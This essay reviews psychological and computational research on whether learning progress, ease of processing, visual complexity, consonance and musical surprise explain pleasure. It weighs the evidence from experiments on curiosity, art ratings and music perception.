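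Learning progress is most useful when the world contains distractions, and other guides can be better when it doesn't. Robust exploration around noise was still an open problem in 2025, according to Hou and colleagues, and Bhaskara and Wang have tested their method only in the small grid. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) proposes a related reward for robots that compares each prediction error with its usual size in that situation, so an error that is always large earns little reward. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that chooses among a huge number of goals by predicting where its own performance is changing. Other systems choose goals by difficulty, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests studying how learning progress and difficulty might work together.

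These experiments show that compression progress, or something like it, can be a useful signal for a learner. Animals may have evolved such a signal because it is useful, but the experiments don't show whether they did.

### Whether people choose by learning progress

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use this signal. In the study, 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, such as the size of a flame, and it determined the food. The second family also varied in a feature that didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random,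 so players couldn't learn to predict it.

After 15 practice turns with each family, the players had 250 turns in which to choose freely. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the others to choose whatever they liked. This is how the two groups divided their time:

| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
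| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

A simple version of the theory predicts neither column. The players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family with nothing to learn. They may have thought it had a rule and expected a large reward for finding it, which would be reasonable for a while. The other group is a bigger problem for the theory. They most often chose the family with a rule about one feature, perhaps just because they liked being right, even though players can learn such a rule quickly and then have no more progress to make.

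Ten and colleagues then tested whether progress influenced individual choices. They calculated each player's recent score on each family and how much that score had changed over the last 15 turns. A model that used both numbers predicted choices better than one that used either alone. It was the best model for 71 per cent of the players told to learn and 74 per cent of the others. Following progress also seemed to help people avoid wasting time. Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who were mainly drawn to families on which they scored badly.

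This is good evidence that people notice their own progress and that it affects what they do, but weaker evidence that progress attracts people in general. The average weight for progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, while the standard deviation between players was about 0.6. Many players must have had weights near or below zero, and a negative weight means that progress made a player less likely to choose a family.

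A second experiment found a clearer attraction to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments that contained noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they moved, their choice of the next environment depended on how much progress they expected to make there and also on how new it looked, which can attract people before they have learned anything.

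People also return to things they have already learned. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) analysed a game in which 175 people chose potions and tried to work out their recipes, with no payment for learning them. Many worked out one recipe after another and then went through the potions again, apparently to rehearse. Rehearsing could still count as progress if they would otherwise have forgotten the recipes. Some language models behaved differently. GPT-5 tended to keep choosing the same potion once it had found the recipe, so it scored better than people during the game, but its score dropped on a surprise test of all the potions.

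Ten and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to progress may also explain why people often prefer moderately complex things. That is plausible, but their experiment varied only how hard things were to learn, and people could prefer a moderately complex picture for other reasons.

### Whether progress feels good

Almost all of this evidence concerns choice and attention. Ten and colleagues asked players to rate the monster families, but the ratings they report concern time spent, progress and interest, not enjoyment. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes learning progress as a proposed trigger of curiosity, which it treats as a motivation to look for information. People can be curious about something without enjoying it, as when they stare at a gruesome accident.

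In a learning machine, a reward is a number that the machine's choices tend to increase, which doesn't require any feeling of pleasure. Schmidhuber's theory is mainly about rewards in this sense, although he also says that people take pleasure in discovering the simplicity of his drawings and asks how an observer should choose art to maximise pleasure. Elsewhere he remembers grinning in the mirror while learning to juggle, as he managed to keep the balls up for one second, then two, then four. The grin is better evidence about feeling than a choice would be, but it could also have come from pride in the skill.

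Learning progress can be defined in a way that guides exploration well but doesn't match what feels good. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a fall in performance should attract a learner just as a rise does. This makes sense for exploration, because a task you suddenly get worse at may have changed and be worth another look. But a pianist whose playing is getting worse doesn't enjoy it as much as one whose playing is improving. If brains use the absolute value of the change in performance to guide curiosity, that signal can't also be the pleasure of learning.

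Schmidhuber doesn't try to explain pleasures that involve little learning, such as a warm bath or the taste of sugar. He divides an agent's reward into two parts, $r = r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$, where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the reward for compression progress and $r_{\text{ext}}$ covers everything else, such as the penalty for bumping into a wall. A theory of valence would have to cover both parts. If sweetness and discovery both feel good, they presumably have something in common, which can't be compression progress.

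Compression progress can also come with misery. Suppose a man is puzzled by his wife's late meetings, a second phone and some odd restaurant bills, and then realises that she is having an affair. One short explanation replaces several unrelated facts and saves many bits, but he feels awful. Schmidhuber could say that the loss in the first part of the reward outweighs the gain in the second. That may be right, and people do sometimes feel a grim satisfaction when things make sense. But then compression progress can predict how someone feels only when nothing else important is happening.

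Within those limits, the claim is testable. Schmidhuber has proposed having people learn to predict a sequence and asking them how rewarding it feels as they improve. On his theory, the ratings should be highest when the predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once they are perfect. The experiment would have to ask about enjoyment separately from interest. It would also need a comparison group who got as many answers right without learning anything, since being right is pleasant too. If enjoyment stayed high after the predictions became perfect, people would be enjoying how easy the sequence had become, and not only the learning.

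## Ease of processing and visual complexity

Psychologists have tested whether ease is pleasant mainly with pictures and simple shapes. Their work followed older attempts to find a formula for beauty in the shapes themselves. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff scored beauty as order divided by complexity. The psychologist Hans Eysenck later scored it as order multiplied by complexity:

$$M_{\text{Birkhoff}} = \frac{O}{C}, \qquad M_{\text{Eysenck}} = O \times C.$$

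We can compare the formulas on a square, a cross with four equal arms, and an irregular shape. As a rough measure, let order be the number of symmetries and complexity the number of sides:

| | Order | Complexity | Order ÷ complexity | Order × complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Cross | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 96 |
| Irregular shape | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 12 |

The cross has all eight of the square's symmetries but three times as many sides, so Birkhoff's formula gives it a third of the square's score and Eysenck's gives it three times as much. Order raises the score in both formulas, but complexity lowers it in Birkhoff's and raises it in Eysenck's.

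Each formula gives implausible results at one extreme. Birkhoff's score rises as a design loses elements but keeps its order, so the best design would be nearly blank. Under Eysenck's formula, extra elements always raise the score, so an irregular shape with a hundred sides would outscore the cross. Giving irregular shapes an order of zero would avoid this, but the result would then depend heavily on how we count order.

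### Processing fluency

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that beauty depends on the viewer as well as the object. They claim that people enjoy an object more when they can process it more easily, or more "fluently". Symmetry, repetition and strong contrast between figure and background all make an object easier to process. On this theory, symmetry is pleasant because it makes processing easier, so something less symmetrical but more familiar could be just as pleasant.

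Reber and colleagues give several reasons why easy processing might feel good. Ease may indicate that the mind is making progress in recognising something, or that it has the knowledge to interpret what it sees. It may also indicate that a thing is familiar and so unlikely to be dangerous.

The most useful experiments keep the picture the same and change only how easy it is to process. Reber and colleagues describe one by Winkielman and Fazendeiro (2003), in which people saw a word before each picture. They liked a picture most when the word named it ("dog" before a dog), less when the word was related ("key" before a lock), and least when it was unrelated ("snow" before a desk).

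In a follow-up, the researchers played strange background music. People who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words. The preference disappeared among those told that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures. This suggests that ease produced a mild good feeling, which people treated as a reaction to the picture unless they had another explanation for it.

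#### Measuring smiles

Ratings alone might reflect how people interpret the question, so researchers have also looked for facial signs of feeling. Winkielman and Cacioppo, in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face* (2001), placed electrodes over the cheek muscle people use to smile and the brow muscle they use to frown. The electrodes can detect movements too small to see.

In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 line drawings of ordinary things, such as a horse or a house, with dots added to make them harder to recognise. Before each drawing, an outline appeared for about 16 milliseconds, and none of the students noticed these outlines. Half the outlines matched the drawing that followed, which made it easier to recognise. Eight students rated their positive reaction to each drawing from 1 to 4, and the other eight rated their negative reaction.

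After a matching outline, students rating their positive reactions showed more activity in the cheek muscle and gave an average rating of 2.46 instead of 2.19. For students rating their negative reactions, the outlines made no significant difference to ratings or muscle activity. This counts against a rival theory that ease has no positive or negative feeling of its own and that people explain it by whatever the experimenter asks about. If that theory were right, the students rating negative reactions should have rated the easy drawings more negatively.

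In a second study, 22 students saw drawings for 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds. Longer displays led to more activity in the cheek and higher liking ratings, although again nobody noticed the difference. In both studies, the effect on the cheek was detectable only in the first two seconds after the drawing disappeared, before the students gave their ratings.

These were small studies. In the first, the difference in ratings is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The students rating negative reactions showed no slight smile at the easy drawings, which is odd if ease is pleasant in itself. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that the smile may depend on whether people monitor their feelings and think them relevant to the task. They also expect reactions to ease to be weak and brief, so the results are poor evidence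 about intense pleasure.

#### What became simpler

In these experiments, the drawing of a horse contained the same lines in the easy and difficult conditions, so the simplicity of the drawing can't explain the students' preference. The results therefore support theories about how an observer processes a stimulus more than theories about the stimulus itself.

These studies don't show that the pleasant experience was simpler or more symmetrical, because they measured the picture, the viewer's face and the viewer's rating, but not the structure of the experience. Recognising a horse at once might bring to mind its colour, its smell and a childhood holiday, while failing to recognise it might be a fairly uniform experience of grey lines. Johnson would need a further reason to think that an easily processed picture produces a symmetrical experience.

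How much people like an image may depend less on how easily they process it than on how easy the processing seems. In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) showed people fake readings of their own skin conductance while they looked at line drawings. People liked a drawing more when the readings suggested they were processing it easily.

Pleasure also seems to depend on how easy something is to process relative to other things. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, Wänke and Hansen (2015) found that repetition made people like items more only when they saw the repeated items mixed with new ones. If people compare ease with what they are used to, a blank wall needn't be pleasant, because it is no easier to look at than they expect.

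Fluency theorists have a similar explanation. Reber and colleagues hold that ease of processing has the most effect when it is surprising and people don't know its source. People know why a blank wall is easy to see, so they may discount the ease. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could make people like moderately complex things best. As complexity rises from a low level, the source of the ease becomes less obvious and liking increases. Eventually the picture becomes hard to process and liking falls.

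### Berlyne and the inverted U

Long before fluency theory, Daniel Berlyne argued that people like moderately complex things best, so a graph of liking against complexity is an inverted U. He explained this by arousal, which is roughly how alert and stirred up an animal is. Moderately complex things produce moderate arousal, and he thought animals tend towards that level.

Van de Cruys and colleagues object that it is unclear why an animal would want to be moderately aroused, and report that later research has largely discredited this part of the theory. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* mentions another possible explanation for the curve, that people enjoy moderate complexity because their ancestors lived in savannas, which look moderately complex. This could explain a taste in landscapes, but it is less convincing for abstract shapes.

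The curve has more support than Berlyne's explanation of it. It also appears when people see the same thing repeatedly. A large meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues (2017), which Van de Cruys and colleagues discuss, found that liking rises with repetition but in most studies falls again after a moderate number of viewings. Berlyne's theory can explain this if each viewing makes the thing simpler for the viewer. A picture might start out too complex, become just complex enough after ten viewings, and be too simple after fifty.

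This explanation also shows why the theory is hard to test. If looking at a picture changes how complex it is for the viewer, the picture has no fixed level of complexity to plot against liking. The choice of pictures matters too, since the most complex picture in one experiment might be only moderately complex in another. If liking rises steadily with complexity, a researcher can always suspect that liking would have fallen had the experiment included more complex pictures.

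Some studies calculate complexity separately for each person. Kidd and colleagues did this with infants in 2012 and 2014, using the sequences each infant had already seen or heard, and found that infants preferred moderately predictable sequences. Infants can't say what they enjoy, so these experiments are better evidence about interest than about pleasure.

Nicki (1970) found that people preferred moderately blurred photographs to sharp or very blurred ones. The moderately blurred photographs also prompted the most guesses about what they showed, with no guess much more convincing than the others. People therefore preferred the photographs they were most uncertain about, but using blur as the measure of uncertainty would misleadingly suggest that they preferred a moderate amount of it.

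### People who like simple pictures and people who like complex ones

The inverted U might also come from averaging people with opposite tastes. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier tested this in *Liking versus Complexity* (2016) by showing 30 people 144 computer-generated grey patterns, each filled with progressively smaller copies of a circle, hexagon, square or triangle. Participants saw each pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. In a second session, they rated its complexity.

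The researchers also estimated each image's Kolmogorov complexity from the size of its compressed file. These sizes had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings of complexity, so for patterns of this kind, compressibility is a good proxy for how simple something looks.

Average liking followed an inverted U. Güçlütürk and colleagues then used a program to group people with similar ratings, and two groups fit best. The 20 people in one group liked the patterns less as they got more complex (the correlation between liking and file size was −0.85), while the 10 people in the other liked them more (0.84). The two groups rated complexity similarly, so they apparently saw the same differences but had opposite preferences.

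Suppose, for example, that the groups rated simple, medium and complex patterns like this:

| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people who like simple patterns | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 people who like complex patterns | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of all 30 | 5.3 | 6 | 3.7 |

Average liking is highest for patterns of medium complexity, so a designer who relied on the average would choose one of these, even though nobody likes them best.

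Güçlütürk and colleagues describe each group's liking with a straight line, but the average of two straight lines is another straight line. The average can form an inverted U only if liking follows a curve in at least one group. It does in the table, where most of the first group's drop in liking comes at the complex end. The averaged curve therefore hides the difference between the groups, but averaging alone doesn't produce its shape.

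Two lines also fitted the ratings better than a single curve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had sorted people by the same ratings they then fitted the lines to. They acknowledge that the study was exploratory. A stronger test would sort people by their ratings of one set of patterns and check whether the groups kept their preferences with another set.

The second group is still a problem for the simplest version of fluency theory, which predicts that people like things less as they become harder to process. *Perceptual Balance, Stability, and Aesthetic Appreciation* reports similar evidence. Its 52 participants rated several kinds of pictures, and liking correlated with complexity at 0.81. Within one kind, called dynamic patterns, the correlation was only 0.49, so some of the overall correlation may have come from people liking one kind of picture more than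 another for reasons that had little to do with complexity.

It is not clear what distinguishes people who like complexity. Güçlütürk and colleagues cite studies that link this taste to creativity, openness to experience and visits to galleries, although the links explain only a little of the variation. *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images* compared people's answers to four questionnaires with their ratings of images that varied in the amount of fine detail. The effects were small and differed between images. People with fewer sensory difficulties saw most images as slightly less complex, so viewers may differ somewhat even in how complex they find a picture.

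These differences rule out a universal law relating how compressible a picture is to how much people like it. They don't refute the symmetry theory, because a person who loves an intricate pattern might have a more symmetrical experience of it than someone who finds it confusing.

### Immediate pleasure and later interest

Most of these studies asked only how much people liked something, which doesn't show whether they liked it because it was pleasant or because it was interesting. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, tested a model that separates the two responses. In their model, people first react automatically, and a picture that is easy to process gives them pleasure. They may then decide to think about it, and if a difficult picture becomes easier to process, they find it interesting.

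Husselman and colleagues explain that whether a viewer reaches the second step depends on how difficult the picture first seems and how much the viewer wants something to think about. The second step can also end in boredom or confusion. Under this model, the same intricate painting could therefore delight one gallery visitor and annoy another who is in a hurry.

In their first study, Graf and Landwehr showed 424 people nine abstract pictures online. An earlier group had rated three as easy to process, three as moderately easy and three as difficult. The participants first rated how easy they found each picture. Half then rated how pleasant the pictures were, and the other half how interesting they were. Some gave this rating as an immediate reaction, while others had to invent a title first. Everyone then rated the ease of each picture again.

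People found the easier pictures more pleasant, as fluency theory predicts. Interest didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of picture. Graf and Landwehr think two effects cancelled out. Easy pictures had a general advantage, but difficult ones had more room to become easier, and people were more interested in pictures that had become easier. Inventing a title increased this gain in ease.

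The evidence for the second effect is weaker than for the first. On a standardised scale, the effect of a picture's fluency on pleasure through its initial ease was between 0.19 and 0.30. Its effect on interest through the change in ease was very small, between −0.034 and −0.003. People also gave their second rating of ease after saying how interesting a picture was, so those who were interested may have paid more attention to the picture and therefore found it easier.

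Consoli (2017) makes a related objection in *Commentary: Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, arguing that interest comes before understanding, when people expect to be able to make sense of something. This fits many ordinary cases. A crossword, for example, is usually more interesting before you finish it. Graf (2018) replies in *Response* that Consoli disputes the definitions and assumptions without addressing the data. But the order of the ratings makes it hard to tell from the data whether interest followed the gain in ease or helped to cause it.

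Graf and Landwehr's second study separated pleasure and interest more clearly. They showed 502 people advertisements for chairs, lamps or bicycles, some with typical designs and some with unusual ones. People found the typical chairs and lamps more pleasant and attractive, but the unusual ones more interesting. Graf and Landwehr also used odd backgrounds, such as a park behind a chair, to make people think harder about what they were seeing. These backgrounds reduced how much more pleasant people found the typical designs.

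The bicycles didn't fit the pattern, because people found the unusual ones better in every respect. Graf and Landwehr considered the bicycle pictures unsuitable and left them out of the main analysis. They may have been right, since people might judge a bicycle by how well they think it would ride. But they decided this after seeing the results, and partly because the results disagreed with earlier research. The model's prediction therefore held for two of the three products.

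The study also used only two levels of typicality, so it can't show where pleasure or interest would be highest. Interest might keep rising as designs became stranger, or it might peak and then fall as people stopped recognising the object as a chair. Researchers would need to test many levels of complexity and collect separate ratings of pleasure and interest at each one.

Difficulty seems most rewarding when people can find meaning in it. Husselman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with abstract art that varied in complexity and in how easily people could interpret it. People rated complex works as more beautiful than simple ones at the three highest of five levels of meaningfulness, but complexity made no significant difference at the two lowest. This fits the two-step model, but we would also expect it if people just enjoyed finding meaning and complex works contained more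 of it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that people enjoy getting from a moderately complex picture to a simple understanding of it, which could explain the taste for both simplicity and moderate complexity. This is close to Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress. Graf and Landwehr's first study gives a reason for doubt, because pleasure depended on how easy a picture seemed at first, before people had spent much time working it out. But people who had to invent a title found the pictures more pleasant than people who reacted immediately did, so some of the pleasure may have come from the effort to understand them.

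## Music: consonance, predictability and surprise

Music is a useful test for all these theories because researchers can calculate how regular a sound is and how predictable each note is. The pleasure of music is also hard to explain by its usefulness. Gold, Pearce and colleagues note in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* that people spend a lot of time and money on music, although it has no clear survival benefit, unlike food or shelter.

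Johnson counts music among the pleasures we wouldn't expect from evolution. He expects the law behind valence to be easiest to see where lyrics, performance and social bonding matter least, as in some classical genres. He also says that most animals don't seem to enjoy human music, but researchers have gotten animals to prefer music to silence by adapting its pitch and tempo to their hearing. If so, a universal law of valence can't be about sounds alone, because the same sound affects different listeners differently.

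### Why some pairs of notes sound smooth

Two notes are consonant if they sound smooth or stable together, and dissonant if they seem to clash. The traditional explanation is that consonant notes have frequencies in simple ratios. When a string or a voice produces a note, it also produces harmonics, which are higher frequencies at whole-number multiples of the lowest one. Suppose we play a note of 200 cycles a second together with a note either a fifth or a semitone above it:

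| Note | Frequencies, in cycles a second |
|---|---|
| Lower note | 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| A fifth above (ratio 3:2) | 300, 600, 900, 1,200 |
| A semitone above (ratio 16:15) | 213, 427, 640, 853, 1,067, 1,280 |

The fifth shares the frequencies 600 and 1,200 with the lower note. The semitone shares none until 3,200, and its first few harmonics are very close to those of the lower note. When two frequencies are close, their waves drift in and out of step, so the sound gets louder and softer. This is called beating, and its rate is the difference between the frequencies. For the semitone, the lowest pair of harmonics beats 13 times a second, the next 27 and the third 40. The inner ear can't fully separate frequencies this close, and we hear the rapid beating as roughness.

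Consonant notes also have high harmonicity, meaning their combined frequencies resemble the harmonics of a single note. Every frequency in the fifth is a multiple of 100, so the two notes together resemble one note of 100 cycles a second. The frequencies in the semitone are multiples of about 13 cycles a second, which is too low to hear as a note. Harmonicity is closer to what Johnson means by symmetry than roughness is, because the wave of the fifth repeats exactly every hundredth of a second.

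But a piano is tuned so that a fifth is very slightly smaller than 3:2. This ratio is irrational, so the combined wave never repeats exactly. The fifth would have no more symmetry than noise if we counted only exact repetitions, but listeners don't hear it as noise. According to *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm*, studies of different tuning systems have found that such deviations from whole-number ratios don't affect how consonant people judge notes to be.

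Beating explains why. In our example, the upper note would be at 299.66 Hz instead of 300 Hz. Its second harmonic, at 599.3 Hz, would beat against the lower note's harmonic at 600 Hz only about twice in three seconds, far too slowly to sound rough. A small change in tuning therefore changes a measure of roughness only slightly, but it can greatly change a score based on exact ratios.

### Infants and the Tsimane

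Johnson cites a 2002 study by Trainor, Tsang and Cheung of infants aged two and four months as suggesting that consonance is a primary factor in which sounds they find pleasant. This would be some evidence that the preference is innate, since infants that young have had little time to learn a musical culture. But two-month-olds have already heard many voices and probably a good deal of music. As in other studies of infants, their behaviour may also show only interest rather than pleasure.

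Adults who have heard little Western music provide a better test. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) found that the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. According to the review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, the Tsimane disliked roughness, as Western listeners do, and could hear harmonicity but had no preference for it.

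A later experiment, *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, compared 31 Tsimane with 28 listeners in Boston. Both groups showed a similar pattern in which pairs of notes they heard as fused into a single sound. They also rated how pleasant the pairs were. The table gives the size of the preference for consonance in standard deviations:

| | Boston | Tsimane |
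|---|---|---|
| Synthetic notes | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Sung notes | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Neither result for the Tsimane can be distinguished from zero. An experiment this small could miss a slight preference, but the difference between the groups is large. McDermott told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the preference depends on exposure to Western music and is not innate. Other researchers have challenged how far the 2016 result generalises. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* adds that a preference can vary between cultures and still have some shared biological basis.

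The Tsimane results rule out a universal law that consonant sounds are pleasant. They don't rule out Johnson's hypothesis, because a consonant sound might produce a more symmetrical experience in Boston than in the Amazon. But the fusion result makes this explanation harder to accept. If both groups hear a fifth as more unified than a semitone, their experiences seem to share at least one feature that a symmetry theorist would expect to matter, yet only one group finds the fifth pleasant. Johnson would have to say which other feature of their experiences differs.

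The shared dislike of roughness fits the theory better. Several studies suggest that it depends less on culture than the liking for harmonicity does. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* reports that culture affects what listeners say about rough sounds but not how they automatically react to them. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* discusses a study of unfamiliar chords in which harmonicity affected musically sophisticated listeners more than others, while roughness affected everyone about equally.

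Studies of people with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty with music, might show whether roughness is enough to make a chord unpleasant, because many of these people can't hear harmonicity. One study found that they disliked roughness as much as other people do but didn't mind dissonant chords. Another found that they slightly preferred consonant chords, and that roughness explained this preference. *Simultaneous Consonance* treats the disagreement as unresolved.

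The most widely shared part of the response to consonance is a dislike of roughness, which depends on how finely the inner ear separates frequencies. This dislike could reflect a universal law of valence, or just a fact about human ears. People can also learn to enjoy rough sounds, or at least music that contains them. In *Toward a theory of aesthetic valence*, the blogger pierreavdb asks whether fans of death metal and industrial techno enjoy the harshness itself, or the rhythm and composition despite it. A theory that equates dissonance with unpleasantness can be right only if they enjoy the music despite the harshness.

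### How a model forms expectations

Consonance concerns notes heard together, but much of the pleasure of music seems to depend on what comes next. Researchers often estimate a listener's expectations with a program called IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music). It learns from a large collection of music how often each note or chord follows each sequence of earlier ones. It also learns from the piece that is playing, so it can assign a higher probability to a phrase that keeps returning. It combines the two sources to calculate the probability of each possible next note or chord.

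The entropy of these probabilities measures uncertainty before the next chord arrives, and the probability of the chord that actually comes determines its surprise. Suppose that at one point in a song the program gives a single chord a probability of 15/16 and four others 1/64 each. At another point it gives one chord 1/4 and twelve others 1/16 each. In bits, we get:

| | Uncertainty | Surprise of the likeliest chord | Surprise of any other chord |
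|---|---|---|---|
| Confident moment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Unsure moment | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |

A chord is most surprising when a different chord was strongly expected. *Cortical and behavioral tracking of rhythm in music* used the program to compare real tonal music with real atonal music, which has no home key. Notes carried an average of 3.0 bits of surprise in the tonal melodies and 7.0 in the atonal ones. That is roughly the difference between guessing among 8 equally likely notes and guessing among 125.

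The surprise the program calculates corresponds to what people report. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, had 25 people rate on a slider how surprising they found each chord in a series of pop songs. For each standard deviation increase in calculated surprise, musicians' ratings rose by 0.53 standard deviations and non-musicians' by 0.32. Musicians presumably have more detailed expectations, so a program trained on thousands of chords matches them better.

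### Surprising chords

The best-known result about expectation and pleasure comes from *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group. In the study, 39 listeners heard the chords of 30 songs from the American pop charts, without melody or words, and continuously rated how pleasant each chord was. They gave high ratings to very surprising chords when they had been confident about what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. Activity in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex reflected this combination of uncertainty and surprise, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes expected rewards, reflected only uncertainty.

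Cheung and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings in 2024, and their estimates make the effect look less dramatic. On average, a chord that was one standard deviation more surprising was 0.31 standard deviations less pleasant. The penalty was smaller when listeners were confident and larger when they were unsure. We can use the estimates to calculate it at different levels of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Effect of one more standard deviation of surprise on pleasantness |
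|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.21 |
| Average | −0.31 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.42 |

On these figures, surprise would make a chord more pleasant only if uncertainty were about three standard deviations below average. So confidence makes surprise less unpleasant for most chords, but surprise would improve very few of them.

The reanalysis also separated two kinds of surprise. IDyOM measures surprise based on knowledge of a style, while a second program measured how different each chord sounded from a fading memory of the previous few seconds. Chords were 0.19 standard deviations more pleasant for each standard deviation of difference on this second measure. A chord can therefore be pleasant both because it contrasts with the recent sound and because it follows the rules of the style. A theory that relates pleasure to one overall level of surprise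 can't explain both effects.

### Surprising melodies

Gold and colleagues tested whole melodies instead of single chords. In their study, 43 people listened to 55 half-minute excerpts of real music, played one note at a time on a synthesised flute, and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded ratings of melodies that the listener recognised. They calculated each melody's average surprise and uncertainty with a version of IDyOM trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorales.

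Liking followed an inverted U for both measures, but the curve was shallow. A model that related surprise to liking with a straight line, and allowed for differences between listeners, explained 25.3 per cent of the variation in ratings; adding a curve raised this to 26.3 per cent. The fitted curve peaked about 1.2 standard deviations below the average level of surprise, so people liked fairly predictable melodies best and very surprising ones least. In a second study, with 27 new listeners and 12 of the melodies, the peak was close to the middle.

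Earlier evidence for the inverted U was weak too. Gold and colleagues cite a review of 57 music studies, only 15 of which found this curve. *Surprise, Liking and Error Perception in Musical Listening* describes another 35 studies as compatible with the curve because liking either rose or fell steadily, as it does on one side of an inverted U. This standard is generous, because only a flat line or a dip in the middle would count against the theory.

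It is even less clear how surprise and uncertainty combine. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* describes the group's earlier finding as a preference for unsurprising melodies when the context is uncertain and surprising ones when it is predictable, similar to the 2019 result for chords. But the combined effect in Gold and colleagues' first study fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and the most surprising melodies were the least liked at both levels of uncertainty. The study does suggest that predictability matters more when listeners are uncertain.

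*Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés, 2025) found the reverse in two large samples of people who indicated which melodies they preferred. An inverted U appeared again, but people preferred small surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger surprises in melodies with high uncertainty. One possible reason for the difference is that choosing between melodies may reveal what interests people, while rating a chord's pleasantness is closer to a report of valence.

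Both teams relate their results to learning. Gold and colleagues argue that predictable notes in an uncertain context help listeners reduce uncertainty. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés argue that a preference for larger surprises in uncertain music is consistent with predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by correcting their predictions. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but if opposite results both support the idea that musical pleasure is a reward for learning, the idea isn't yet precise enough to predict either result.

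### Rhythm and the urge to move

Rhythm also creates expectations, and syncopation breaks them by stressing weak beats or the gaps between beats. Researchers call the pleasant urge to move to music "groove". In *4/4 and more, rhythmic complexity more strongly predicts groove in common meters*, listeners rated clips of music in different metres. They judged a rhythm more complex when its pulse had higher entropy, whatever the metre, but complexity predicted groove better in common metres. This could be because listeners who don't know a metre have no firm expectations for syncopation to break.

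Some expectations about rhythm may need little experience. *Human newborns form musical predictions based on rhythmic but not melodic structure* recorded the brain activity of 49 sleeping newborns while they heard piano melodies by Bach and versions with the notes shuffled. Their brains seemed to anticipate the timing of notes but not their pitch. This doesn't show what infants enjoy, however. Even in adults, an urge to move is closer to wanting than to pleasure, so a study of groove needs separate ratings of pleasure and the urge to move.

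### Which theory fits music best

The symmetry theory covers consonance in the most detail and expectation in the least. When Cheung and colleagues estimated the effects of surprise, they controlled for each chord's own dissonance, so the effects must come from something else. Context can matter a lot. In Pierreavdb's example, a sustained major chord is pleasant for a few seconds and then boring, but after half an hour of chaotic, dissonant orchestral music it can be overwhelming. A symmetry theorist can reply that the whole experience is more symmetrical in the second case. But then nobody can work out the symmetry from the sound, so music loses its main advantage as a test of the theory.

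Processing fluency explains the findings on chords better than those on melodies. Predictable chords are presumably easier to process, and on average people find them more pleasant. Reber and colleagues also proposed that ease of processing has the most effect when it is unexpected, which would explain why people especially like a predictable chord at an uncertain moment. But fluency doesn't explain why the most predictable melodies weren't the best liked.

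Repetition should help to separate fluency from compression progress, since each hearing makes a melody easier to process but leaves less to learn. In Gold and colleagues' second study, people heard the same 12 short flute melodies seven times in one sitting and liked them less by the end. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* reports nine studies in which 1,185 adults heard melodies in a scale that no established musical culture uses. They came to like the melodies they heard more often, if these fitted the structure of the scale. We would expect this difference if learning is pleasant, because an unfamiliar scale offers much more to learn than a short melody in a familiar style.

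Compression progress also predicts that listeners will have nothing left to learn from the simple melodies first, so their preferences should move towards complex ones over the seven hearings. But Gold and colleagues found no significant change in the curve relating liking to surprise. With so few listeners and melodies, the study could have missed a small shift, but it gives no positive evidence of one.

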